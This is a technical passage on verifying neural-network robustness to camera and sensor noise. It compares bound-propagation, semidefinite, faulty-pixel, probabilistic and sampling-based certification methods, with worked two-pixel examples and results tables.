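The developers chose the threshold τ to keep false alarms on fire-free recordings within the permitted rate. The detector had handled the lowest intensity satisfactorily in random tests, so verifying the property means checking whether it also does so in the worst case.

The table shows the α,β-CROWN results alongside those for the previous section's simpler property, that a stronger fire never scores below the baseline.

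| Property | Inputs | Proofs | Counterexamples | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger fire | 1 | 1,134 (56.39%) | 877 | 0 |
| Any blur, position and intensity | 4 | 548 | 212 | 1,251 |

The verifier decided every one-parameter query on a single processor core. For blur, it had a graphics processor and four hours per query, yet 62% of the queries timed out. Counterexamples took 44 seconds on average, and proofs more than two hours. The developers attribute the greater difficulty of the blur queries to their richer set of parameters. But these queries also contain the surrogate, whose 256 hidden neurons come before the detector, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of three more inputs from that of a nonlinear encoding.

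*veriFIRE* gives the number of blur queries as 1,698 in the description of the experiment but 2,011 in the results, and the three outcomes sum to 2,011. The stated average time of 2,188 seconds over all blur queries can be reproduced only by counting each timeout as zero. Counting timeouts at the full four hours gives an average of about 11,100 seconds, or just over three hours per query.

The proofs hold for the surrogate, not for the manufacturer's function. The developers measured the surrogate's error on separate test data and consider it negligible because it was smaller than the sensor's noise. This is a reasonable engineering argument, but it leaves a gap in the proof because the error could be larger at a setting the test data missed, and the noise set includes neither this error nor fresh sensor noise.

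Near the threshold, a small error in the surrogate can lead the verifier to prove a false property. Suppose an effect brightens the first pixel of the two-pixel network by up to 0.51, but the surrogate models brightening only up to 0.49. The smallest margin is 0.02 with the surrogate and −0.02 with the true effect, so the verifier would prove a property that does not hold.

The gap could be closed if someone proved that the surrogate's error never exceeds a bound e at any of the 25 pixels. The encoding would add an independent error between −e and e to each of the surrogate's outputs, and a proof using this encoding would cover the manufacturer's function. This would raise the number of inputs from 4 to 29, and the problem already times out more than half the time. The developers plan to verify the surrogate in future work.

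Line bounds on the manufacturer's function would remove the need for a surrogate, so every proof would apply to the function itself. Only 25 pixels change, so there would be few curves to enclose. But this method requires a guaranteed limit on how fast the simulation's output can change, and the verifier would have to check its counterexamples for false alarms. The 212 counterexamples already found can be checked the same way now, by running the manufacturer's function at each reported position, blur and intensity to see whether the detector really misses the fire.

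## Ellipsoids, balls and faulty pixels

Some sets of noise limit the pixels jointly, which a box cannot do because it bounds each pixel separately. In an ellipsoid around correlated Gaussian noise, a large change in one pixel leaves less room for changes in the others. With faulty pixels, the set limits how many pixels change but not how much each one changes.

### From an ellipsoid to a ball

For correlated Gaussian noise with covariance matrix Σ, the most likely pixel changes v form the ellipsoid vᵀΣ⁻¹v ≤ r². The probability that the noise falls inside this ellipsoid depends on r and the number of pixels. *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (2025) uses ellipsoids for random network inputs.

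A verifier can handle this ellipsoid after a change of variables. Any covariance matrix factors as Σ = L·Lᵀ, and the ellipsoid is exactly the set of changes v = L·p with ‖p‖₂ ≤ r. L becomes a linear layer in front of the network, as with haze or gain, and the new input set is a ball.

Bound propagation ends with a linear lower bound on the margin, c + a·v. Its exact minimum over each set is:

box of half-width ε: c − ε·‖a‖₁

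ball of radius r: c − r·‖a‖₂

ellipsoid: c − r·√(aᵀΣa)

Here ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute coefficients and ‖a‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. In a box, the worst image has every pixel at one end of its interval. In a ball, the worst image is a distance r from the clean one, in the direction opposite to a. In general, a limit on the ℓp norm of the noise gives a penalty in the dual norm ℓq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For the ellipsoid, aᵀΣa is the variance of a·v, so the worst case is r standard deviations below the clean value.

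A ball doesn't necessarily fit sensor noise better than a box. Independent Gaussian noise on d values typically has length σ√d, which is about 55σ for a small colour photograph with 3,072 values. A ball of that radius also contains images in which one value changes by 55σ and the rest are unchanged. The sensor will practically never produce such an image, and a box would exclude it.

### What separate relaxation loses

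Suppose the noise set of the two-pixel network is a ball of radius r. Each neuron receives a sum between −√2·r and √2·r, so its upper line is h ≤ z/2 + (√2/2)·r. Adding the two lines gives

h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + √2·r ≤ (1 + √2)·r

This certifies the ball for r below 0.414. Using the enclosing box would certify only r below 1/3. The true limit is 0.5, which the Lipschitz certificate reached.

The last step used the ball exactly, so the remaining error must come from the upper lines. Since ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2, and the two input sums z1 and z2 add up to 2·x1,

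h1 + h2 = x1 + (|z1| + |z2|)/2

Separate relaxation replaces both |z1| and |z2| by their maximum, √2·r, but the two neurons cannot reach those maxima on the same image. The first reaches its maximum at (0.71r, 0.71r), where the second receives 0. On every image, z1² + z2² = 2(x1² + x2²) ≤ 2r², so |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2r. Hence h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + r ≤ 2r, and the bound 2r is exact.

### Semidefinite relaxation

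That argument needs the squares of z1 and z2, which the linear relaxations of the earlier sections do not contain. Semidefinite relaxation includes them by making products of variables into variables of their own. Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, set out the derivation. It starts from an exact description of a ReLU:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h·(h − z) = 0

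The last condition makes h equal to either 0 or z. Let y be the list containing 1, all pixels and all neuron outputs, and let P = y·yᵀ be the matrix of their pairwise products. The ReLU conditions and the limit x1² + x2² ≤ r² are linear in the entries of P. For any list of weights w, wᵀPw equals (w·y)², which is never negative, so P is positive semidefinite. P also has rank one, because it comes from a single list. The relaxation drops the rank condition, the only nonconvex one, and keeps the rest. The resulting problem is convex, but some of its solutions correspond to no image.

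For the two-pixel network, semidefinite relaxation is exact on a ball. On a box of half-width ε, it gives h1 + h2 ≤ (1 + √2)·ε and certifies robustness for ε below 0.414. The true threshold is 0.5, and relaxing each neuron separately can certify at most 1/3.

The matrix has about n² entries for n variables, and solving time grows roughly as n³, so doubling the network makes solving take about eight times as long. Maleki and colleagues reduce the computation by keeping only selected products and requiring consistency for pairs of variables instead of the whole matrix. They also try faster relaxations first and use slower ones only for the competing classes that remain undecided. On a fully connected MNIST network with box noise, this cascade matched the certified accuracy of the full semidefinite method and cut the average time by up to 86%.

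### SDP-CROWN

Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, bring the coupling between neurons into ordinary bound propagation. Suppose a layer's input sums z lie in a ball of radius ρ around zero, the rest of the bound weights the layer's outputs by c, and α-CROWN proposes the slopes g. Then

c·ReLU(z) ≥ g·z − ρ·‖min(c − g, g, 0)‖₂

where the minimum applies to each neuron separately. Standard bound propagation has the ℓ1 norm in place of the ℓ2 norm. In the two-pixel network, c = (−1, −1), g = (−1/2, −1/2) and ρ = √2·r. The constant term improves from −√2·r to −r, so SDP-CROWN certifies every r below 0.5.

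For n neurons, the ℓ1 norm is at most √n times the ℓ2 norm, so the constant term can shrink by a factor of up to √n. It shrinks by that much only if all neurons contribute equally. If just one contributes, nothing changes. The proof covers a single ReLU layer on a ball centred at zero, and it concerns the constant term rather than the final margin. (One passage in the paper says "at least" √n, but the theorem gives "at most".)

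When the ball has another centre ẑ, the constant term becomes

−½·[λ·(ρ² − ‖ẑ‖₂²) + ‖φ‖₂²/λ], with φ_i = min(c_i − g_i − λ·ẑ_i, g_i + λ·ẑ_i, 0)

Any λ above zero gives a valid bound, so the verifier can optimize λ by gradient ascent together with the slopes. This adds one number per layer, whereas a full semidefinite relaxation adds about n².

Each deeper layer needs its own ball. SDP-CROWN computes the radius by multiplying r by the largest factor by which each weight matrix can stretch a change. The balls therefore stay small only if the network stretches changes little, so Chiu and colleagues retrained all nine of their test networks to do this. The table gives certified accuracy on 200 images, with the average time per image in brackets. The Lipschitz column gives results computed from only the product of the layers' stretching factors.

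| Network | Radius | Correct under attack | β-CROWN | Lipschitz | SDP-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.0 | 54% | 36% (302 s) | 29% | 32.5% (2.5 s) |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 0.3 | 84.5% | 16% (257 s) | 77.5% | 81.5% (12 s) |
| MNIST, ConvLarge | 0.3 | 84% | 0% (307 s) | 77% | 79.5% (88 s) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A | 24/255 | 55.5% | 20% (201 s) | 39% | 49% (12 s) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | 24/255 | 59.5% | 3% (193 s) | 33% | 49.5% (16 s) |
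| CIFAR-10, CNN-C | 24/255 | 47% | 35.5% (63 s) | 36.5% | 42.5% (10 s) |
| CIFAR-10, ConvSmall | 24/255 | 52.5% | 17.5% (146 s) | 33% | 43.5% (9 s) |
| CIFAR-10, ConvDeep | 24/255 | 50.5% | 30.5% (133 s) | 39.5% | 46% (25 s) |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | 8/255 | 72.5% | 5% (289 s) | 47.5% | 63.5% (73 s) |

The largest network has about 65,000 neurons, far too many for full semidefinite relaxation. But the simple Lipschitz bound also beats β-CROWN on eight of the nine networks, so the special training explains much of the success. Chiu and colleagues write that SDP-CROWN approaches the tightness of semidefinite solvers, but their results on the only network small enough for the solver they tested don't support this. The solver certified 53% of the images, taking 0.3 hours per image, and SDP-CROWN certified 32.5%.

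### Complete verification over a ball

Splitting neurons into on and off cases also works on a ball. In each final case, where no neurons are left to split, the ball adds the constraint ‖x‖₂ ≤ r, which turns the linear program into a second-order cone program. Standard solvers solve these programs efficiently, so a verifier that solves every final case this way is complete, apart from numerical error. A mixed-integer solver can also include the ball as a constraint. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) does this for networks with two-valued weights and activations.

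In the two-pixel network with r = 0.45, standard linear bounds prove only that the margin is at least −0.09. Splitting both neurons proves the true minimum of 0.1 with three cases, and SDP-CROWN proves it without splitting. In a large network, loose bounds leave too many cases unresolved, which is why β-CROWN so often ran out of time in the table above.

Ordinary networks are also difficult for SDP-CROWN. A weight matrix usually turns a ball into a tilted ellipsoid. SDP-CROWN encloses this in a second ellipsoid whose axes line up with the individual neurons, and the second can be far too wide in the directions where the first is narrow. The two-pixel network avoids this problem because its first layer stretches every direction equally.

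Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, keep the tilted ellipsoid as a constraint, so the first layer's input set is exact. Each deeper layer's input set carries over only the error already present in the layer before. The exact semidefinite condition would involve a large dense matrix, so they replace it with a stricter condition on the matrix's row sums. This takes much less computation to check, especially for convolutional layers, where most entries are zero. Their method also sets the slopes freely instead of taking them from α-CROWN.

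They then put the new bound into β-CROWN's branch-and-bound search. The next table shows the results on five networks without the special training, again for 200 images. The methods that split had a limit of 150 seconds per image. "NOR" and "Adv" are parts of the networks' names.

| Network | Radius | Correct under attack | β-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | New bound | New bound with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
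| MNIST, CNN-small NOR | 0.15 | 98% | 29.5% | 42% | 69% (10 s) | 86.5% (27 s) |
| MNIST, CNN-small Adv | 0.25 | 98.5% | 2.5% | 33% | 90.5% (4 s) | 96.5% (7 s) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-small NOR | 8/255 | 75.5% | 24% | 34.5% | 51.5% (21 s) | 61.5% (40 s) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 32/255 | 63.5% | 12.5% | 9% | 39.5% (25 s) | 49% (49 s) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4 | 32/255 | 53% | 12.5% | 14.5% | 37.5% (21 s) | 42% (43 s) |

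The Lipschitz product certified no images on any of these networks. With the new bound and splitting, the share of images with neither a certificate nor a successful attack fell to between 2% and 14.5%. On the largest network from the previous table, the same search certified 70.5% of the images, two percentage points below the upper limit set by attacks.

These balls are still small compared with camera noise. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of only 0.6 brightness levels typically has a length of 32/255 across 3,072 values. On an MNIST digit, which has fewer values, a radius of 0.25 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.3 levels.

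### A few faulty pixels at unknown positions

The noise set for up to k faulty pixels at unknown positions is an ℓ0 set. Each faulty pixel may take any value from black to white. The name comes from the ℓ0 "norm", which counts the nonzero changes.

Minimising a linear function over this set is easy, because the largest possible decrease is the sum of the k largest decreases that individual pixels can cause. If one of the two pixels in the running example is faulty and can move by up to 0.4 in either direction, each neuron's input sum stays between −0.4 and 0.4, because only one pixel moves at a time. Linear bounds then give h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 0.4 ≤ 0.8 and prove the true smallest margin, 0.2, whereas they gave −0.2 on the box with ε = 0.4.

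With more faulty pixels and a deeper network, one bound for the whole set is usually too loose. Checking every choice of positions separately is impractical, since five pixels can occupy a 28 × 28 image in 2.4 trillion ways. *FocusBranch* therefore groups the choices. Each group has a focus set S of pixels and a level l, and contains the choices with at most k − l faulty pixels outside S. For k = 5, the group with S = {pixel 17} and l = 1 contains all of the roughly 15.5 billion choices that include pixel 17, and a single positive bound proves them all safe.

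If the bound for such a group is negative, the search adds a second pixel to S in every possible way and raises l to 2. It skips any new group that an earlier proof covers. Once S contains all k positions, only a small box remains, and a mixed-integer solver decides it.

The search can also start with a large focus set and break it into smaller, overlapping ones. Every group of l pixels from the large set must lie within at least one of the smaller sets. For example, the sets {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and {2, 3, 4} cover all six pairs that can be formed from four pixels. Before searching, FocusBranch tests a sample of groups, estimates the total time for each starting level, and picks the fastest plan. The method is complete if the mixed-integer solver is complete.

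The table combines the results for eleven networks that classify digits or clothing, with a limit of 30 minutes per image. CoVerD+top-t-GP is the strongest earlier tool in the comparison.

| Faulty pixels | Choices of positions | Problems | Proofs by FocusBranch | Proofs by CoVerD+top-t-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80 million | 940 | 940 | 940 |
| 4 | 15.6 billion | 849 | 839 | 782 |
| 5 | 2.4 trillion | 740 | 641 | 375 |
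| 6 | 316 trillion | 646 | 367 | 131 |

The problems exclude images with a known counterexample, but some of the unproven ones may have undiscovered counterexamples. Both ways of splitting help: with five faulty pixels on one network, FocusBranch proved 61 of 70 problems, compared with 49 when it could only add pixels to S and 56 when it could only break S up. Larger networks are much harder. On one with 34,688 neurons, FocusBranch proved eight of nine problems with three faulty pixels, in 13 minutes on average.

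An ℓ0 set that lets up to k pixels take any value from black to white suits a network that receives the sensor's pixels directly. If the camera first averages blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, one dead pixel changes its block's average by at most 1/64 of the range, or four of 256 brightness levels. Demosaicing can spread the fault to neighbouring pixels, which then also count towards k.

FocusBranch also assumes that all the other pixels are clean. Readout noise of up to ε in every pixel would violate that assumption, but the linear step could account for it exactly. It would subtract a noise penalty of ε·|a_i| for every pixel, plus the extra amount for the k pixels that could lower the function furthest beyond their penalties.

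## Bounding the probability of failure

Because shot noise and readout noise are unbounded, every box or ellipsoid leaves some of the noise out, so a certificate for such noise has to state how often the prediction may fail. For noise v drawn from a stated distribution, the failure probability is

p = Pr[ m(x0 + v) ≤ 0 ]

A probabilistic verifier computes a guaranteed upper bound on p, and usually a lower bound too. This is harder in principle than ordinary verification, because one counterexample settles an ordinary problem, while p depends on the total probability of all counterexamples. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025) point out in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* that the problem is #P-hard. A fast method for it could also count the solutions of any 3-SAT formula, whereas a fast ordinary verifier could only find one.

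### Counting all noise outside a safe set as failure

Any ordinary certificate already gives a bound on p. If a verifier has proved a noise set N safe, the prediction can fail only when the noise leaves N, so

p ≤ Pr[ x0 + v is outside N ]

Suppose each pixel of the two-pixel network has independent Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25. The box is safe for every half-width below 0.5, which is 2σ. Both pixels stay within 2σ of their clean values with probability 0.9545² ≈ 0.911, so the failure probability p is at most about 8.9%.

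The true value is much lower. The prediction fails when x1 reaches 0.5, which has a probability of 2.28%. It also fails when x1 + x2 or x1 − x2 reaches 1, and each of these has a probability of 0.23%. The true value therefore lies between 2.28% and 2.75%, and subtracting the overlaps gives 2.46%.

Much of the excess comes from harmless noise. Darkening the first pixel by more than 0.5 takes the image out of the box, but the prediction doesn't change as long as the second pixel stays within 0.5 of its clean value. Removing the box's limit on darkening the first pixel lowers the bound to 6.7%.

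Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, use ellipsoids instead of boxes. For Gaussian noise, the chi-squared distribution gives the probability that the noise stays inside an ellipsoid of a given size. A semidefinite relaxation then bounds the network's outputs over the ellipsoid, and the largest ellipsoid that can be proved safe this way gives the best bound on p. In the running example, this ellipsoid is a disc of radius 0.5, and the noise falls outside it with probability e⁻² ≈ 13.5%.

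Fazlyab and colleagues also give a version for noise when only its mean and covariance are known. By Chebyshev's inequality, noise on d values lies more than r standard deviations from its mean with probability at most d/r². For the disc, d = 2 and r = 2, so the bound is 2/4, or 50%. The bound is loose, but it holds however heavy the tails are.

Their own test network had two inputs and at most 50 hidden neurons. Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, later tried the semidefinite method on 60 toy networks with 5 or 16 inputs, where it proved none of the 49 true properties. On networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, it ran out of memory every time.

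Treating all noise outside the certified set as failure works best when the noise is small compared with that set. Suppose a verifier has certified a 32 × 32 colour photograph for a box with ε = 8/255, and the noise is Gaussian with σ = 1/255. Each of the 3,072 values leaves its interval only if its noise exceeds 8σ in magnitude, so p is at most about 4 × 10⁻¹². This bound depends on the Gaussian tails. With logistic noise of the same standard deviation, it rises to 0.3%.

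### How the gap grows with the number of pixels

A linear classifier shows how much this bound can lose, because its failure probability has an exact formula. Let the margin be c + a·v, with independent noise of standard deviation σ on every value. The distance from the clean image to the decision boundary is D = c/‖a‖₂, and

p = Φ(−D/σ)

Only the noise component that points towards the boundary affects the probability of failure, and its standard deviation is σ regardless of the number of pixels. The probability of failure is therefore 1% when the boundary is 2.33σ away.

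A safe ball can prove the same 1% bound only if it contains at least 99% of the noise. For 3,072 values, that takes a radius of about 57σ, so the boundary would have to be more than 24 times as far away as necessary. At that distance, the classifier's true failure probability would be below 10⁻⁷⁰⁰.

The table gives the distance, in units of σ, needed to prove p ≤ 1% with each method. The values in the last column are for pixels of equal weight, which is the worst case for a box.

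| Image | Values | Exact formula | Safe ball | Safe box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example's size | 2 | 2.33 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| MNIST digit | 784 | 2.33 | 30 | 122 |
| 32 × 32 colour photograph | 3,072 | 2.33 | 57 | 258 |
| Input to VGG-16 | 150,528 | 2.33 | 390 | 2,095 |

If the classifier depended on a single pixel, the box would need only 4.65σ for the colour photograph. A real network lies between these extremes, and its boundary is curved, so the formula doesn't apply directly. The main difficulty is still that nearly all of the noise lies far from the clean image, in directions that hardly change the margin, while a set-based proof must also cover the direction that changes it most.

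PROVEN, which Weng and colleagues published in 2019, avoids part of this loss. It uses ordinary bound propagation to compute a linear lower bound on the margin, m ≥ c + a·v, that is valid on a large set D. An ordinary verifier would now look for the worst image in D, but PROVEN calculates how often the linear function falls below zero. For independent Gaussian noise,

p ≤ Pr[ x0 + v is outside D ] + Φ(−c/(σ‖a‖₂))

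If D is the ball that holds 99% of the noise on 3,072 values, an ordinary proof needs c to exceed 57σ‖a‖₂. PROVEN needs c to be only 2.33σ‖a‖₂ to prove that the probability of failure is at most 2%.

The relaxation must still be valid throughout D, where many neurons may be unstable. In the two-pixel network, linear bounds give m ≥ 1 − 2ε − x1 on the box of half-width ε. With σ = 0.25, the best choice of ε gives only p ≤ 32.5%, barely better than the 33.2% from the largest box that linear bounds can certify. There is little dimensional loss to recover with two pixels, so most of the looseness in the bound comes from the relaxation.

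Wang and Tsiotras re-implemented PROVEN, whose code is not public, and tested it on 22 MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. It never averaged more than 0.05 seconds per problem, but the share of problems it solved ranged from 97% on a small convolutional network to 3% on the hardest network.

### Adding up safe and unsafe boxes

Branch and bound can remove the relaxation error by dividing the noise into regions. Boetius and colleagues' tool, PV, divides the input space into boxes and uses CROWN to try to prove each one entirely safe or entirely unsafe. It adds the probability of each decided box to the safe or unsafe total and splits the undecided boxes with the highest probability. At any moment,

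total unsafe probability ≤ p ≤ 1 − total safe probability

In the two-pixel network, every image with x1 ≥ 0.5 fails, so the unsafe total is 2.28%. The region with x1 < 0 and |x2| < 1 is safe and has a probability of 50.0%. The box with x1 from 0 to 0.5 and |x2| < 0.5 is also safe and adds 45.6%. Together, these three regions bound p between 2.28% and 4.45%. Cutting the last box at x1 = 0.25 lets its left part extend to |x2| < 0.75, which lowers the upper bound to 2.99%. CROWN's bounds are looser than the exact margins used here, so PV would need more boxes.

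The boxes can be unbounded, so PV does not have to cut off the tails of a Gaussian. Where a region has no upper limit, PV splits it at ever larger values, until the part beyond has almost no probability. PV needs a simple formula for the probability of each box, which for independent noise is the product of the interval probabilities. Correlated Gaussian noise needs the same added linear layer as before, with independent noise as its input.

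Boetius and colleagues prove that the two bounds converge to p if the decision boundary has zero probability and the search eventually splits every dimension. BaBSB, the splitting rule that worked best in their tests, does not guarantee the second condition. Alternating it with splits of the longest side guarantees it and performed about as well.

The next table shows PV's bounds on how often three ACAS Xu networks violate a safety property when their five inputs are uniformly distributed. PV ran on a desktop computer without a graphics processor.

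| Network | After 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N4,3 | 0.17–2.92% | 0.61–2.26% | 1.12–1.75% | 1.43% |
| N4,9 | 0.00–3.31% | 0.00–1.55% | 0.08–0.29% | 0.15% |
| N5,8 | 0.90–4.13% | 1.55–3.10% | 1.97–2.57% | 2.20% |

Another tool, ProVe_SLR, took between 4.5 and 12.5 hours to compute each exact value. The largest problem in the paper has eight inputs and describes people's incomes rather than images. PV did not solve it within an hour.

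*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that tries to place the cuts better. The method runs the network on random points from an undecided box and keeps mainly those whose outputs are close to violating the property. It then fits a regression tree, which separates safe samples from unsafe ones through a series of yes-or-no cuts, each on a single input. The leaves of the tree are smaller boxes, and the method uses CROWN to try to prove each one safe or unsafe. The samples affect only where the cuts are placed, so a bad sample can waste time but can't make the bounds wrong.

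On nine ACAS Xu networks with Gaussian inputs, the method took 47 to 386 seconds, and the final bounds were 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points apart. The smallest gap was on the network that Li and colleagues had used to choose the method's settings. For a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the method took at most 34 seconds, but the gaps ranged from 8 to 65 points, and a 65-point gap gives little information about whether the controller is safe.

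Li and colleagues report that ordinary branch and bound failed to finish within two hours on all nine ACAS Xu networks. That baseline always halves the longest side of a box, but Boetius and colleagues had already found a better rule. Their PV results are for a different input distribution, so the two papers don't show which method is faster.

Nine inputs are far too few to represent independent noise in every pixel, but enough for many of the encodings in earlier sections. For example, a network with an added layer for haze, gain and offset has three inputs. If the distribution of each input is known from measurements, this kind of search can bound how often their combined effect changes the prediction.

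For a single parameter, the exact list of flips along a line gives the failure probability directly. The haze example with margin |s − 0.3| − 0.1 fails for s between 0.2 and 0.4. If the haze thickness s has an exponential distribution with mean 0.1, the failure probability is e⁻² − e⁻⁴, or about 11.7%.

### Splitting neurons when every pixel is noisy

Wang and Tsiotras's method, BaB-prob, splits neurons instead of inputs. In the two-pixel network, each of the two neurons can be on or off, which gives four regions where the margin is linear. At σ = 0.25, the failing part of each region has a probability of 0 if both neurons are off, 0.12% if only one is on, and 2.22% if both are on. Adding up all four regions gives 2.46%, the exact probability of failure.

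In a deeper network, bound propagation gives only a lower and an upper linear function for a neuron's input sum. For some images, these functions don't determine whether the neuron is on or off. BaB-prob counts an image towards the lower bound on the probability of success only if the image certainly belongs to the region and certainly has a positive margin. It counts an image towards the upper bound if both are possible. The search always splits the region with the largest gap between its two bounds. Once no unstable neurons remain, the bounds are equal, so the method is complete for ReLU networks if it can compute the probabilities exactly.

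The choice of which neuron to split again affects the speed. One version of BaB-prob fixes all unstable neurons in the first layer before it moves to the second, so it never splits a neuron whose input sum is uncertain. This version worked best on fully connected networks. For convolutional networks, which have many more neurons, Wang and Tsiotras used BaBSR scores and skipped neurons with too much uncertainty.

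Each method had to determine whether the prediction stays the same under Gaussian noise with a probability of at least 95%. The table shows the share of 30 images per network for which each method settled this, either way, within 120 seconds. The last column gives the better version of BaB-prob and its average time.

| Images | Network | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | fully connected, 2 layers of 256 | 70% | 33% | 100% (0.25 s) |
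| MNIST | fully connected, 10 layers of 1,024 | 7% | 7% | 57% (65 s) |
| MNIST | convolutional, 2 layers, 64 channels | 37% | 0% | 57% (62 s) |
| CIFAR-10 | fully connected, 10 layers of 1,024 | 50% | 43% | 100% (7 s) |
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional, 2 layers, 16 channels | 87% | 27% | 100% (0.5 s) |
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional, 4 layers, 32 channels | 3% | 0% | 33% (85 s) |

With only a few inputs, the order reverses. On the ACAS Xu problems from the 2025 competition, PV solved 92% and BaB-prob 48%.

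The image results are of limited use for cameras because they cover much less noise than real photographs contain. On CIFAR-10, Wang and Tsiotras chose the noise so that 99.7% of it fell within a ball of radius 0.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation is about 0.04 of an 8-bit brightness level, less than 1/70 of that in the cleanest SIDD photographs. They also excluded the other 0.3% of the noise, so for the full Gaussian a proof guarantees only that the failure probability is at most 5.3%.

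Each problem also compares the correct class with only one randomly chosen rival. Nine such proofs, one per rival, would show only that the total failure probability is at most 45%, before adding the probability of the removed tail. Proving a total bound of 1% would require a much stricter limit for each rival.

The biggest weakness is how BaB-prob computes the probability of each region. The regions are no longer boxes, so their probabilities can't be found by multiplying the probabilities of separate pixels. Wang and Tsiotras instead estimated each probability from 100,000 random draws. Their results therefore hold with high confidence, above 99.99% for nearly all solved problems, but not with certainty. Exact integration would remove this limitation, but they say it can be slow for high-dimensional noise.

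### Running the network on random noise

If confidence is enough, it may be simpler to test the network itself. Suppose someone draws n independent noisy images and the network classifies all of them correctly. With a failure probability of p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 1% gives the 99% upper bound

p ≤ 1 − 0.01^(1/n) ≈ 4.6/n

So 460 draws without a failure give a bound of about 1%, and 460,000 give 0.001%. The formula doesn't depend on the number of pixels or the size of the network. It needs no relaxation, and it works equally well for blur, row noise, compression or any other effect a program can simulate.

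Correct predictions on 180 randomly drawn inputs are enough to rule out a failure probability above 5% with 99.99% confidence. BaB-prob used 100,000 draws per region to reach a similar conclusion, although its draws only required evaluating linear functions. Direct sampling needs more draws if some of them fail, and it can need very many when the failure probability is close to the 5% limit. Still, any probabilistic verifier that gives a statistical answer should have to beat direct sampling. Wang and Tsiotras used sampling in their toy experiments to decide which answers were correct.

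Sampling also does well in the running example. With 10,000 draws, about 246 should fail, and the 99% confidence upper bound on the probability of failure would be about 2.8%, compared with the safe box's bound of 8.9%.

This result is weaker than a proof because the 99% confidence refers to the random draws, and a network with a higher failure probability could still pass the test up to 1% of the time. Someone who tests 10,000 images separately should expect up to about 100 of the bounds to be wrong. Making all of them hold together with 99% confidence raises each bound from 4.6/n to 13.8/n, so keeping the bounds the same size requires about three times as many draws.

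The bound also applies only to the noise distribution that was sampled. If the sensor warms up and its readout noise doubles, the old draws no longer give a valid bound. A box certificate remains valid for any distribution, and only the share of the noise it covers has to be recalculated. Sampling also gives no protection against an attacker, who does not draw noise at random.

The bound often applies to only one clean image. Drawing a new photograph and new noise each time instead bounds the average failure rate over the population of photographs. Even if that average is low, a particular image can fail half the time. The draws must also be independent, which successive video frames are not. A fixed pattern of sensor noise can cause the same failure in every frame, even when the average failure rate over many cameras is low.

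Very small probabilities are the hardest to bound by sampling. A camera that takes 30 pictures per second produces 108,000 in an hour, so p = 0.001% means about one failure per hour. Showing that p is below 10⁻⁹ takes about 4.6 billion draws without a failure. In the earlier example with ε = 8/255 and σ = 1/255, a single box certificate gave a bound of 4 × 10⁻¹², which would take more than a trillion draws to match. For bounds this small, both the certificate and the program that generates the draws need a trustworthy model of the noise distribution's tails.

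### Conformal guarantees for whole pictures

A segmentation network returns a class for every pixel, so a user may want to know which pixels are reliable. If the user runs the network on some noisy images and picks the pixels whose class never changed, the 4.6/n bound can't be applied to those same draws, because they were already used to choose the pixels.

Conformal methods avoid this by using two separate sets of draws. The first set gives a rough range for every class score at every pixel. For each noisy image in the second set, the method finds the factor by which all the ranges must grow to contain every score in that image. It sorts the m factors and enlarges the ranges by the ℓ-th smallest. On average over repetitions of the procedure, all the scores of a new noisy image then lie inside the ranges with probability at least

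ℓ/(m + 1)

A user usually wants a statement about the ranges from a single run. If the method takes the largest factor, ℓ = m, the ranges cover at least a share 1 − δ of the noise with confidence 1 − (1 − δ)ᵐ. For 99.9% coverage with 99% confidence, m must be at least 4,603. This is the same sampling bound as before, with failure defined as a score leaving its range. The bound does not depend on the number of pixels, because each picture contributes a single factor.

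If the lowest possible score of the correct class at a pixel is above the highest possible score of every other class, the pixel keeps its label whenever the scores stay inside their ranges. With 99.9% coverage, all such pixels keep their labels at the same time in at least 99.9% of noisy images. If the correct class's range overlaps another class's range, the pixel's status is unknown.

In 2025, Hashemi and colleagues published a conformal method for segmentation networks that aims to keep the ranges from becoming too wide when the output has many dimensions. Its guarantee covers a stated share of the noise with a stated confidence, and assumes that future noise comes from the same distribution as the sampled noise. The Lipschitz certificates of Massena and colleagues hold with certainty, but only for very small noise. A conformal guarantee can cover noise of realistic size if someone can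 simulate that noise faithfully or photograph the same scene repeatedly.

### Sampled ranges inside a verifier

PT-LiRPA (Marzari et al., 2025) uses random sampling to tighten ordinary linear bounds. It runs the network on random images from the noise set and uses the resulting values to estimate the range of each neuron's input sum, rather than computing a guaranteed range. The estimated ranges are usually narrower, so the verifier can return "safe" on problems where guaranteed ranges are too wide to give a result.

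The observed range may be too narrow, in which case the triangle excludes some true behaviour of the network. After n independent draws, the chance that more than a share δ of the noise set, measured by the sampling distribution, produces values above a neuron's observed maximum is at most (1 − δ)ⁿ. For one neuron, 4,603 draws give 99% confidence that this share is at most 0.1%. The shares for different neurons can add up, and the bound does not limit how far a value can fall outside the observed range.

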